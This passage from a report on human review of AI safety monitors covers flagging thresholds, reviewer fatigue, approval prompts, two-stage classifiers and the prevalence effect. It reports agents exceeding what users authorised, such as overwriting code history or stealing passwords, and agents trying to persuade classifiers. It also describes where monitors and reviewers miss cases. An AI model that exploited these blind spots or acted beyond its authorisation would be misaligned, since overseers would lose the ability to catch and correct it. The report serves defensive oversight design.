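| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | 86% correct | Worse |
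| Verdict, evidence, reasoning and confidence | 84% correct | Worse |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it brought no significant overall gain. Showing a confidence level did not protect them, although the level was always low for these cases. Only quoted evidence, shown without reasoning or a verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotes may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. When several raters used the quoted evidence and voted, the combined system reached 91.3%.

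In a later round with more practised raters, quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the full output with a confidence level significantly reduced it. An organisation that designs its display for new reviewers may therefore have to change it as they improve.

Xu and colleagues instead showed people a model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues treat this as evidence of over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence than in the fact-checking study because people did not do worse when the model was wrong. They did tend to settle on the first suggestion, even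 when the second was correct.

Checking a wrong reason can make reviewers more confident in it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered difficult questions on law, surgery and an artificial language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many who found no evidence against the answer took that as support for it. A list of research questions written by the same model did not help. People who had the list answered 73% correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't.

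These participants were mostly not experts and could not easily have found the right answer alone. A security engineer who reads code every day may be harder to mislead. But a reviewer who reads a fluent explanation of why a transcript looks like sabotage, and then spends ten minutes looking for signs of it, is in much the same position as the freelancers. The reviewer's judgment is no longer independent of the monitor's, so it is weaker evidence for the flag than it seems.

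### When to show evidence without a verdict

A reviewer of flagged transcripts can't avoid knowing the monitor's verdict, because the flag itself is the verdict. But it is a weak one, since a PPV of 8.3% means that only about one flag in twelve is right. Telling the reviewer this leaves much more room for judgement than telling them "the agent is hiding its actions from the user". The organisation can show only the user's request and the passages that set off the flag, and withhold stronger claims, such as a severity rating or an argument that the agent meant to deceive.

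Hiding the monitor's verdict suits cases when reviewers are better than the monitor at telling real misbehaviour from harmless work, as the raters were when the AI had low confidence. It makes less sense when the monitor is clearly better. In the colour experiments, people would have done best on average by following the aid, and hiding its verdict would have made them do worse.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the monitor's reasons. In the experiment with three defendants described earlier, people who did this were much less likely to follow the AI's mistake, and Jain and colleagues cite other work in which a compulsory first decision reduced over-reliance. But Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 study in which people depended on an aid about equally whether they saw its verdict before or after the image. Committing to an answer may matter more than seeing the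 evidence first.

Selected passages can mislead too. A monitor may highlight a harmless deletion and miss a stolen password 200 lines later, so reviewers need the whole transcript and enough time to read past the highlights. People who respond to urgent alerts often don't have that time. If their first step is only to pause a run, they should see the reason at once, since they can restart the run if the reason turns out to be wrong. A second person who hasn't read the reason can then examine the transcript before anyone decides what the agent did.

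## Setting the flagging threshold to what reviewers can handle

Reading a whole transcript takes time, and the monitor's threshold largely determines how many transcripts reviewers have to read. The textbook method for choosing a threshold weighs misses against false alarms. It assumes that someone checks every flag with the same care. That assumption fails once reviewers receive more flags than they can handle.

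### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A. With base rate p, hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the average cost per transcript is

p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fA.

Lowering the threshold slightly adds a thin band of transcripts to the flags. Let L be how many times as often bad transcripts get scores in that band as harmless ones do. The odds of misbehaviour in the band are then L × p/(1 − p). Flagging the band saves M for each bad transcript in it and costs A for each harmless one, so it lowers the average cost whenever

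L × p/(1 − p) > A/M.

The best threshold is the score at which flagging a transcript and not flagging it have the same expected harm. This means flagging a transcript if its odds of misbehaviour are higher than A to M, where A is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any transcript with odds above 1 to 100.

When scores follow the bell curves described earlier, L equals exp(d's − d'²/2) at a score of s, and the best threshold is

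d'/2 + ln[(1 − p)A / (pM)] / d'.

The table applies this formula to the invented monitor, with ten minutes for each check.

| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Hits | False alarms | Flags | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 false alarms | 2.88 | 77 | 200 | 277 | 46 hours |
| 150 false alarms | 2.33 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 182 hours |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1.80 | 96 | 3,560 | 3,656 | 609 hours |

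The monitor's original threshold of 2.33 is therefore right if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm does no harm beyond the ten minutes it takes to check, catching one more case has to be worth about 25 hours of work to justify this threshold. It takes that much checking because, as described earlier, only about 1 in 150 of the flags just above the threshold is right.

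The base rate matters as much as the relative harm of misses and false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another assistant's recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had reached it, the models' miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the total number of errors would rise from 202 to 300. At that base rate, the detailed accounts are worth including only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

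If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 were flawed, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, because 999 of the 1,000 recommendations could cause a false alarm and only one could be missed. Chen and colleagues also point out that false alarms send correct work back to the people the automatic check was meant to relieve.

### When there are more flags than reviews

The rule counts a bad transcript as caught once the monitor flags it, even if nobody reviews the flag. Suppose an organisation has time for 300 careful reviews per 100,000 transcripts, or about 50 hours of work. At the original threshold, the invented monitor raises 1,089 flags, of which 90 are real cases, and a random 300 of them would contain about 25 real cases. Raising the threshold to 2.88 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.2% and the hit rate to about 77%. Reviewers can then read all 277 flags, 77 of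 which are real cases.

| False alarm rate | Flags | Real cases among them | Real cases found in up to 300 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 277 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.5% | 584 | 85 | 44 |
| 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 25 |
| 10% | 10,089 | 99 | 3 |

Reviewers find the most cases when the flags just fill the available time, which here means about 300 flags and 78 real cases. A higher threshold leaves some of their time unused, while a lower one means they still review 300 flags, but each is less likely to be a real case.

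If reviewers sorted the 1,089 flags by score and opened the top 300, they would find the same 78 cases. The threshold therefore matters most when alerts interrupt people one at a time, or when the monitor gives no usable score.

With the threshold raised to 2.88, the monitor misses 23 bad transcripts instead of 10. The organisation could instead find more reviewers to read the other 812 flags, which would take about 135 hours and find 13 more bad transcripts, or roughly one every ten hours. If it really thinks a miss is as bad as 150 false alarms, it should do this, because finding one bad transcript is then worth about 25 hours of review.

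### Simulated fatigue

Reviewers with too many flags may not do 300 careful reviews and then stop. They may hurry through all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying code. A language model scored each action's risk, and the system sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed that after n reviews the reviewer's reliability would be

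max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

This reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of recognising a dangerous action by two percentage points, until that chance reaches 20%.

Without reviewer fatigue, the expected-cost rule favoured escalating almost every action, because Turan had counted a missed dangerous action as 5 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the action's severity. When fatigue was included, escalating every action was worse than escalating about two thirds of them.

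| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each harmless action sent to the reviewer uses up attention that a later dangerous one will need. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed decline in attention and that no people took part. The labels are also open to dispute, because when a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

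The escalation rates of 64% to 72% don't apply to ordinary traffic, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. Where only 1 case in 1,000 is bad, the best rate would be far lower. If Turan's formula held for a reviewer with a capacity of 300 who worked through all 1,089 of the invented monitor's flags, the reviewer would catch about 39 real cases. At the higher threshold, the reviewer would catch all 77 real cases that the monitor flags.

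### Measured fatigue and approval prompts

Some evidence of real fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Asking about every action is equivalent to setting the threshold so low that every action is flagged. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly every action if nearly all of them were harmless.

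Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

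This is a company's study of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Part of the decline could arise because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Still, the direction of the result matches the chemical-plant experiments, where students with an extra task ignored more alarms.

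The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, whereas the reviewer in Turan's simulation catches every dangerous action when fresh. Cutting the number of prompts may therefore help less than the simulation suggests, unless people also read the remaining prompts more carefully. They might if prompts were rare, but the experiment compared early prompts with late ones, not people who got few prompts with people who got many. The experiment provides some evidence that care declines over a session, but the claim that safety is highest when only some actions are escalated still rests on a simulation.

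A threshold that is too low can also leave an organisation with no review at all, because people can bypass the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Auto mode, the default for most individual and team plans since August 2026, also makes each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and sometimes asks the user. The system falls back on manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because a false alarm usually leads to a retry instead of an interruption, the expected-cost rule justifies a lower threshold.

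In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say that organisations that use agents should rotate their overseers and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. They don't measure how much these steps would help.

### Adding a second monitor

How well a second monitor filters the first one's flags depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the second monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

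| Arrangement | Real cases left | False alarms left | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented monitor alone | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Second monitor with independent mistakes | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second monitor that misses the same bad transcripts and repeats half of the false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

If the two monitors' mistakes are independent, people get 181 flags, of which 81 are real cases. Raising the first monitor's threshold until it produced 181 flags would leave about 71 real cases, so adding the second monitor works better than raising the threshold, even though the second monitor drops nine real cases.

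When the second monitor checks only the transcripts the first one flagged, shared misses do no further harm, because the first monitor has already missed those transcripts. Shared false alarms do cause harm, because they leave reviewers with 590 flags. Cutting these to 300 would require a stricter second monitor, which would probably discard real cases too. Shared misses matter more when the second monitor checks the transcripts the first one didn't flag. An independent monitor with a 90% hit rate would find nine of the ten misses there, while one that misses the same transcripts as the first would find none.

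Auto mode's classifier has two stages of this kind. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, and the miss rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last three columns apply those rates to 100,000 actions, assuming a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

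| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also discards roughly one in nine of the real cases that reach it. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on the kind of case. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in a stress test on 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because many of the risky actions were file edits that never reach the classifier.

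In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. Another stage that reads the same words may well make the same mistake, so a new stage is more useful if it has information that the earlier ones lacked, as OpenAI's last layer does by comparing transcripts with network logs. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

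People and classifiers can also miss the same problems. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that it allowed. Adding their refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Giving a stage more information doesn't always help, however. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the agent's account of its work grew more elaborate. That model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Two Claude models changed much less. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads, but for the opposite reason, to stop the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something.

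At a large company, automatic stages have to discard nearly all flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents each week and that, after automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review, so it is unclear how many real cases are missed.

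Anthropic has also described a method that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal misuse, such as click farms, in which each interaction looks harmless on its own, but a summary can leave out the detail that would have exposed the misuse.

### Alarm budgets

An organisation can fix the number of alarms in advance and set the threshold to produce that many, instead of estimating how bad each kind of error is. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, for a system that predicts which of nine symptoms will get much worse within 30 days of a cancer treatment. The oncologists on the team chose an alarm rate of 10%, which they thought would identify high-risk patients without overloading staff.

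Nausea got worse after 9.2% of treatments. With this budget, the nausea alarms had a PPV of 28.5% and caught 34.5% of the cases. But a budget of 10% for each of nine symptoms led to at least one alarm before 35.7% of all treatments, so Yuan and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the total at 10%.

| Budget | Treatments with an alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each symptom | 35.7% | Over three times the intended load |
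| 10% in total, in equal shares of 1.11% | 10% | Higher PPV, but fewer cases caught |
| 10% in total, with one risk threshold of 41% for every symptom | 10% | Higher PPV for seven symptoms, but no alarms at all for nausea or anxiety |

When a monitor looks for several kinds of misbehaviour, a user or on-call engineer may get alerts about all of them, even if each kind has its own team and budget. A single probability threshold uses reviews efficiently, but it can suppress alerts about rare kinds of misbehaviour, which may be the most harmful. The expected-cost rule handles this better. If missing an attempt to steal the model's weights would do 100 times as much harm as missing an unwanted file deletion, the monitor should flag attempted theft at about a hundredth of the odds.

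Yuan and colleagues simulated the alarms on past records, so no clinician had to respond to them. They chose the 10% figure by judging what staff could handle. An organisation can get a better estimate by timing some careful reviews and counting how many its reviewers finish in a week.

A fixed budget also hides changes in the traffic, because the number of flags stays the same. If misbehaviour in the invented monitor's traffic doubled to 200 cases, a budget of 300 flags would catch about 148 of them, and the misses would rise from 22 to 52, but the flag count would still be 300. It therefore makes sense to limit the flags for routine review but not the most serious alerts.

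### Backlogs

A threshold that suits an ordinary week can produce more flags than reviewers can handle during an incident. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks, and the agents could continue to misbehave in the meantime.

The example is hypothetical and somewhat overstates the problem. At ten minutes each, 5,000 reviews would take about 830 hours, which 21 people could complete in a week. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe incident. Flags from one incident also tend to have a common cause. If they all come from the same training run, reviewers can read 20 of them, pause the run and leave the rest for later.

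Fast review doesn't guarantee a fast response, though. In the September incident at OpenAI described earlier, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert.

Filling every available review is risky even in normal times. If the invented monitor raises 277 flags on average and they arrive independently, chance alone will push the number above 300 in about 8% of periods. Real flags come in clusters, so overloads will be more frequent. A count above 350 would almost never occur by chance if flags were independent, so the count itself could serve as an alarm. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments watch for lengthening review times as a similar warning sign.

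When the threshold changes, the statistics that overseers see have to change too. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the sample panel's figure for real cases would change from "about 1 flag in 12" to about 28 in 100, and finding a real case would take about 36 minutes of checking instead of two hours. The panel would also have to show that the monitor misses 23 bad transcripts in 100 instead of 10.

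## Keeping reviewers able to spot rare real cases

Even reviewers who have time for every flag may still miss real cases, because most flags are harmless and people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures made of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

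Professionals also miss more real cases when those cases are rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which were cancers, they missed 12% of the cancers.

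### Why people miss rare cases

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they stop looking sooner or demand stronger evidence. In the experiment with tools, people decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. In a later simulation of baggage screening, weapons appeared in either 50% or 2% of bags. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that the lower rate mainly made people less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. A reviewer of transcripts could make either mistake, by skimming the last 500 lines or by reading a suspicious command and deciding that the user probably wanted it.

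Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people who searched for rare or common targets. If mind wandering is the main cause, breaks and varied work may help reviewers more than a new standard of evidence would.

Reviewers are sometimes right to demand stronger evidence. Suppose a reviewer can tell real cases from harmless ones among the invented monitor's flags with a d' of 2. The table applies the expected-cost rule to this reviewer's decisions.

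| Reviewer's standard | Real cases caught, out of 90 | Harmless flags escalated, out of 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors if half of all flags were right | 76 | 159 |
| Fewest errors at the actual PPV of 8.3% | 38 | 14 |
| Least harm at 8.3%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation | 81 | 240 |

A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will dismiss more than half of the real cases. Scoring reviewers on accuracy encourages this. Changing the rewards can help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when different targets earned unequal rewards, although prevalence still affected their search more than reward did.

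### When rarity makes people see more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to count more ambiguous cases as the rare kind. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants saw 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer after the first 200, participants began to call purple dots blue. In another experiment, participants played members of an ethics board judging 240 research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones once unethical proposals became rare. Warning people about the change, telling them to be consistent and paying them for consistency did not stop the effect in the dot experiments.

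Feedback may explain why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and looser in others. Lyu and colleagues analysed the answers of 51 people who judged similar dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. When people learned after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue as blue became rare. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Their d' hardly changed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms and try to make fewer, while those without it notice only that they keep saying no, and so start to say yes more often.

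In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when 20% of trials contained one than when 80% did. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, missed about as many at both rates but raised more false alarms at the lower rate.

The widening effect is less reliable than the prevalence effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals look for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast as blasts became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's strictness changed significantly. The paper also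 cites experiments in which people who knew that a target was rare became stricter without feedback.

A panel that displays a PPV of 8.3% shows reviewers that few flagged cases are real, so it could make them too reluctant to escalate. It should therefore come with an escalation rule. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation, reviewers should escalate any case they think has more than about a 5% chance of being real.

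Reviewers of AI monitors also tend to get lopsided feedback. A colleague will probably tell them when they escalate a harmless case, but they may never find out that they dismissed a real one. So nearly all the errors they hear about are false alarms, which should make them stricter about what counts as misbehaviour. Reviewers who get no feedback might instead start counting more things as misbehaviour.

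If reviewers widen their definition of misbehaviour as it becomes rarer, they could hide an improvement. Suppose misbehaviour fell by half, so that the invented monitor's flags included 45 real cases instead of 90. If reviewers also began to count 45 ambiguous flags as misbehaviour, they would still report 90, and the PPV would not seem to have fallen. A written definition may not prevent this, since instructions did not prevent it with the dots. Reviewers can also relabel some old cases without seeing their earlier answers, to check whether their standard has changed.

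### Rare among flags, far rarer among silences

About 1 in 12 of the items the invented monitor flags is a real case, compared with about 1 in 9,900 of the items it doesn't flag. The prevalence effect could therefore make reviewers miss more real cases, both when they review flags and when they audit unflagged items for cases the monitor missed.

Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the real cases they read, as the radiologists did in normal work. They would recognise 63 of the 90 real cases among the flags and record the other 27 as false alarms, so the measured PPV would be 5.8% instead of 8.3%. If the organisation displays the lower figure, reviewers may require even more evidence before they call a case real.

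Someone who audits what a monitor didn't flag sees even fewer real cases than someone who reviews its flags. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items usually contains no misses, so a careful auditor and a careless one will usually report the same result.

Rare kinds of misbehaviour are probably the easiest to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

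Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which people judge pictures in seconds, so it is unclear how large the effect is when someone reads a transcript for ten minutes.

### A field experiment with medical labellers

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested several remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. The 290 participants looked for blast cells. Two thirds of the images stood for ordinary unlabelled work, and participants got no feedback on them. In every group, 20% of these images showed blast cells. The remaining third had known answers, and participants got feedback on them and won prizes based on how they labelled them.

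The researchers showed some participants feedback images that were 20% blasts and others feedback images that were 50% blasts. They also asked some participants for a yes-or-no answer and others for a probability.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. These rates were similar for both kinds of answer. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

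Probabilities became more useful when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers for each image. The table shows the results for the groups in which 20% of the feedback images were blasts.

| Combined answer | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who said yes | 28% | Under 3% |
| Average probability | Much lower than 28% | Under 3% |
| Average after recalibrating each person's probabilities | About 55% | Under 3% |
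| The same average, itself recalibrated | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibration replaces a probability p with a corrected value f, using the formula

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β.

The number α stretches or shrinks differences between the odds, and β shifts all the odds up or down. If α were 1 and β were 1.5, for example, an average of 36% would become 72%. The researchers estimated the actual values from the feedback images, whose answers they knew.

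Correcting each person separately made the misses worse. The paper suggests that this method can overcorrect when targets are rare, and that each person may see too few known cases for a stable estimate. The resulting averages were much too low. Of the images with averages between about 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters showed blasts. Correcting the averages moved many of these images above 50%, which turned misses into hits.

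Image classifiers trained on the different sets of labels showed much the same pattern of errors. An organisation that trains its next monitor on reviewers' decisions could therefore pass the reviewers' misses on to that monitor.

### Remedies and their costs

**Planted test cases.** Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, but note that its performance data are classified.

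The researchers ran four experiments of their own in which people searched for rare letters, and they added 50 trials that always contained a target. In the last experiment, people found 74% of the ordinary targets with the added trials and 69% without them. False alarms did not increase.

When every planted trial contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. A reviewer shown planted file deletions may likewise get no better at noticing password theft, so the planted cases need to cover many kinds of misbehaviour, especially the most harmful.

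Planted cases also have to look like real flagged work, and someone has to know which cases are planted so that a test doesn't halt a training run. Planted cases suit people who review many flags, because a user who gets one flag a month would soon see more tests than real cases.

**Feedback with more real cases** means that reviewers practise on a mixture of real and harmless cases and learn the answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reviews earlier attempts to counter the prevalence effect. Most failed, including one that forced people to answer more slowly. Bursts of trials with feedback and many targets helped people find more targets but also raised false alarms. Falsely telling people that they had missed targets had the same result. An organisation that wants reviewers to trust its statistics should not lie to them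 in this way.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, explains that both methods change how often people expect to see a target. The planted letters did not increase false alarms, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Transcripts are probably harder to judge, as blood cells are, so reviewers who catch more real cases will probably escalate more harmless ones too.

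**Probability answers** take almost no effort to collect, but in the field experiment they did not reduce individual misses. They let the organisation, rather than each reviewer, choose the cut-off for escalation. The organisation first has to check reviewers' probabilities against cases with known answers.

Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding a second reader reduced the prevalence effect and one in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), a study of mammogram reading, found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

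When two people read each case, it is safer to escalate it if either of them suspects it is real. Majority votes can miss more cases than individuals do. In earlier data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of blasts when 10% of cells were blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. This happens because a majority vote makes a miss more likely when each person is already more likely to miss a case than to catch it. If either reader can escalate, two readers who each miss 30% of real cases would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent. The true figure would be higher, because both readers become more reluctant to flag a case when real ones are rare. Escalations of harmless cases could also nearly double.

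**Outside audits of unflagged transcripts.** A reviewer who has spent the morning dismissing flags may be too reluctant to identify a real case when they turn to transcripts the monitor didn't flag. *How one block of trials influences the next* studied this carry-over with images of skin lesions. On average, people were less willing to report a target after a run of trials with feedback in which targets were rare, and more willing after a run in which they were common. An auditor from outside the live queue would start without this carry-over, but the evidence is indirect, and a long run of harmless transcripts could make anyone careless.

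Planted cases help here too, preferably when the auditor doesn't know which transcripts the monitor passed. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 random transcripts that the monitor passed, mixed with 50 planted cases, and finds 40 of the planted cases but no real misses. Because the auditor recognised only 80% of the planted cases, the upper limit on misses among all passed transcripts rises from the 297 calculated earlier to about 370. It also makes sense to test auditors before choosing them. In a study of 141 students, Peltier and Becker found that people who were good at finding common targets also tended to be good at finding rare ones, so a short test in which half the cases are real would help identify suitable auditors.

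The next table gives the extra work for the invented monitor at ten minutes per transcript.

| Remedy | Extra hours |
|---|---|
| 243 planted cases, so that a quarter of the queue is bad | 41 |
| 100 practice cases with feedback, half of them real | 17 |
| Nine probability answers for each flag instead of one | 1,452 |
| A second reader for all 1,089 flags | 182 |
| A second reader for only the 65 urgent flags | 11 |
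| An audit of 1,000 silences with 50 planted cases | 175 |

The second reading of urgent flags is probably the best place to start, since 50 of those 65 flags are real. Raising the monitor's threshold also makes real cases a larger share of the queue, but the monitor then misses more of them.

### Reporting planted cases and PPV separately

Planted cases raise the share of bad cases that reviewers see. If an organisation adds 110 of them to the invented monitor's 1,089 flags, reviewers get 200 bad cases among 1,199, or 1 in 6, while the panel still shows that 1 flag in 12 is correct. Reviewers may conclude that the panel is wrong. Anyone who calculates the PPV from the whole queue would get 16.7%, about twice the monitor's real PPV.

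Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a set of cases with the real prevalence, and choosing the prevalence in the feedback cases separately. For a monitor with planted cases, this means tracking three figures separately.

| Figure | Example | Cases it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PPV of live flags | 1 in 12 | A random sample of live flags, with no planted cases |
| Share of bad cases in the queue | 1 in 6 | Live flags and planted cases together |
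| Share of planted cases that reviewers caught | 77 of 110 | Planted cases only |

The panel should call only the first figure the share of flags that are right. A second line can explain the difference:

> About 1 in 12 live flags is correct. We also add test cases to your queue. With those included, about 1 in 6 cases contains misbehaviour. After you answer, you will see whether the case was a test.

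Dividing the first figure by the third can correct for real cases that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of planted cases and confirm 5.8% of live flags, the true PPV is probably about 5.8% / 0.7, or 8.3%. This works only if planted cases are as hard to recognise as real ones and reviewers rarely mistake harmless cases for misbehaviour.

Showing reviewers both rates could weaken the benefit of planting targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and the panel shows reviewers that real ones are still rare. In most of their experiments, participants got feedback only after planted trials, so they could tell which trials were planted, and they still improved. But they did not see a separate rate for ordinary trials, so it is unclear whether they would still improve if shown both rates.

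Telling reviewers that some cases are planted carries another risk, because they may mistake a real case for a test and respond too slowly. The system should therefore reveal a test only after the reviewer has answered, and reviewers should treat every flag as real until then.

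## Testing whether overseers rely on the monitor appropriately

Once an organisation has chosen its statistics, display and threshold, it should check whether overseers make better decisions with them. Neither how much overseers say they trust the monitor nor how often they agree with it measures this, though both are easy to collect. An overseer who copied every verdict of the invented monitor would agree with it 100% of the time and judge 98.99% of transcripts correctly, but would correct none of its 999 false alarms or 10 misses.

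Agreement can also rise without any improvement in decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations for a random subset of cases. The judge agreed with the algorithm in 75.5% of cases when shown its recommendation and 69.9% when not, but made mistakes at the same rate.

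Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of decision quality, because they don't predict well how often people agree with an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

### Measuring reliance case by case

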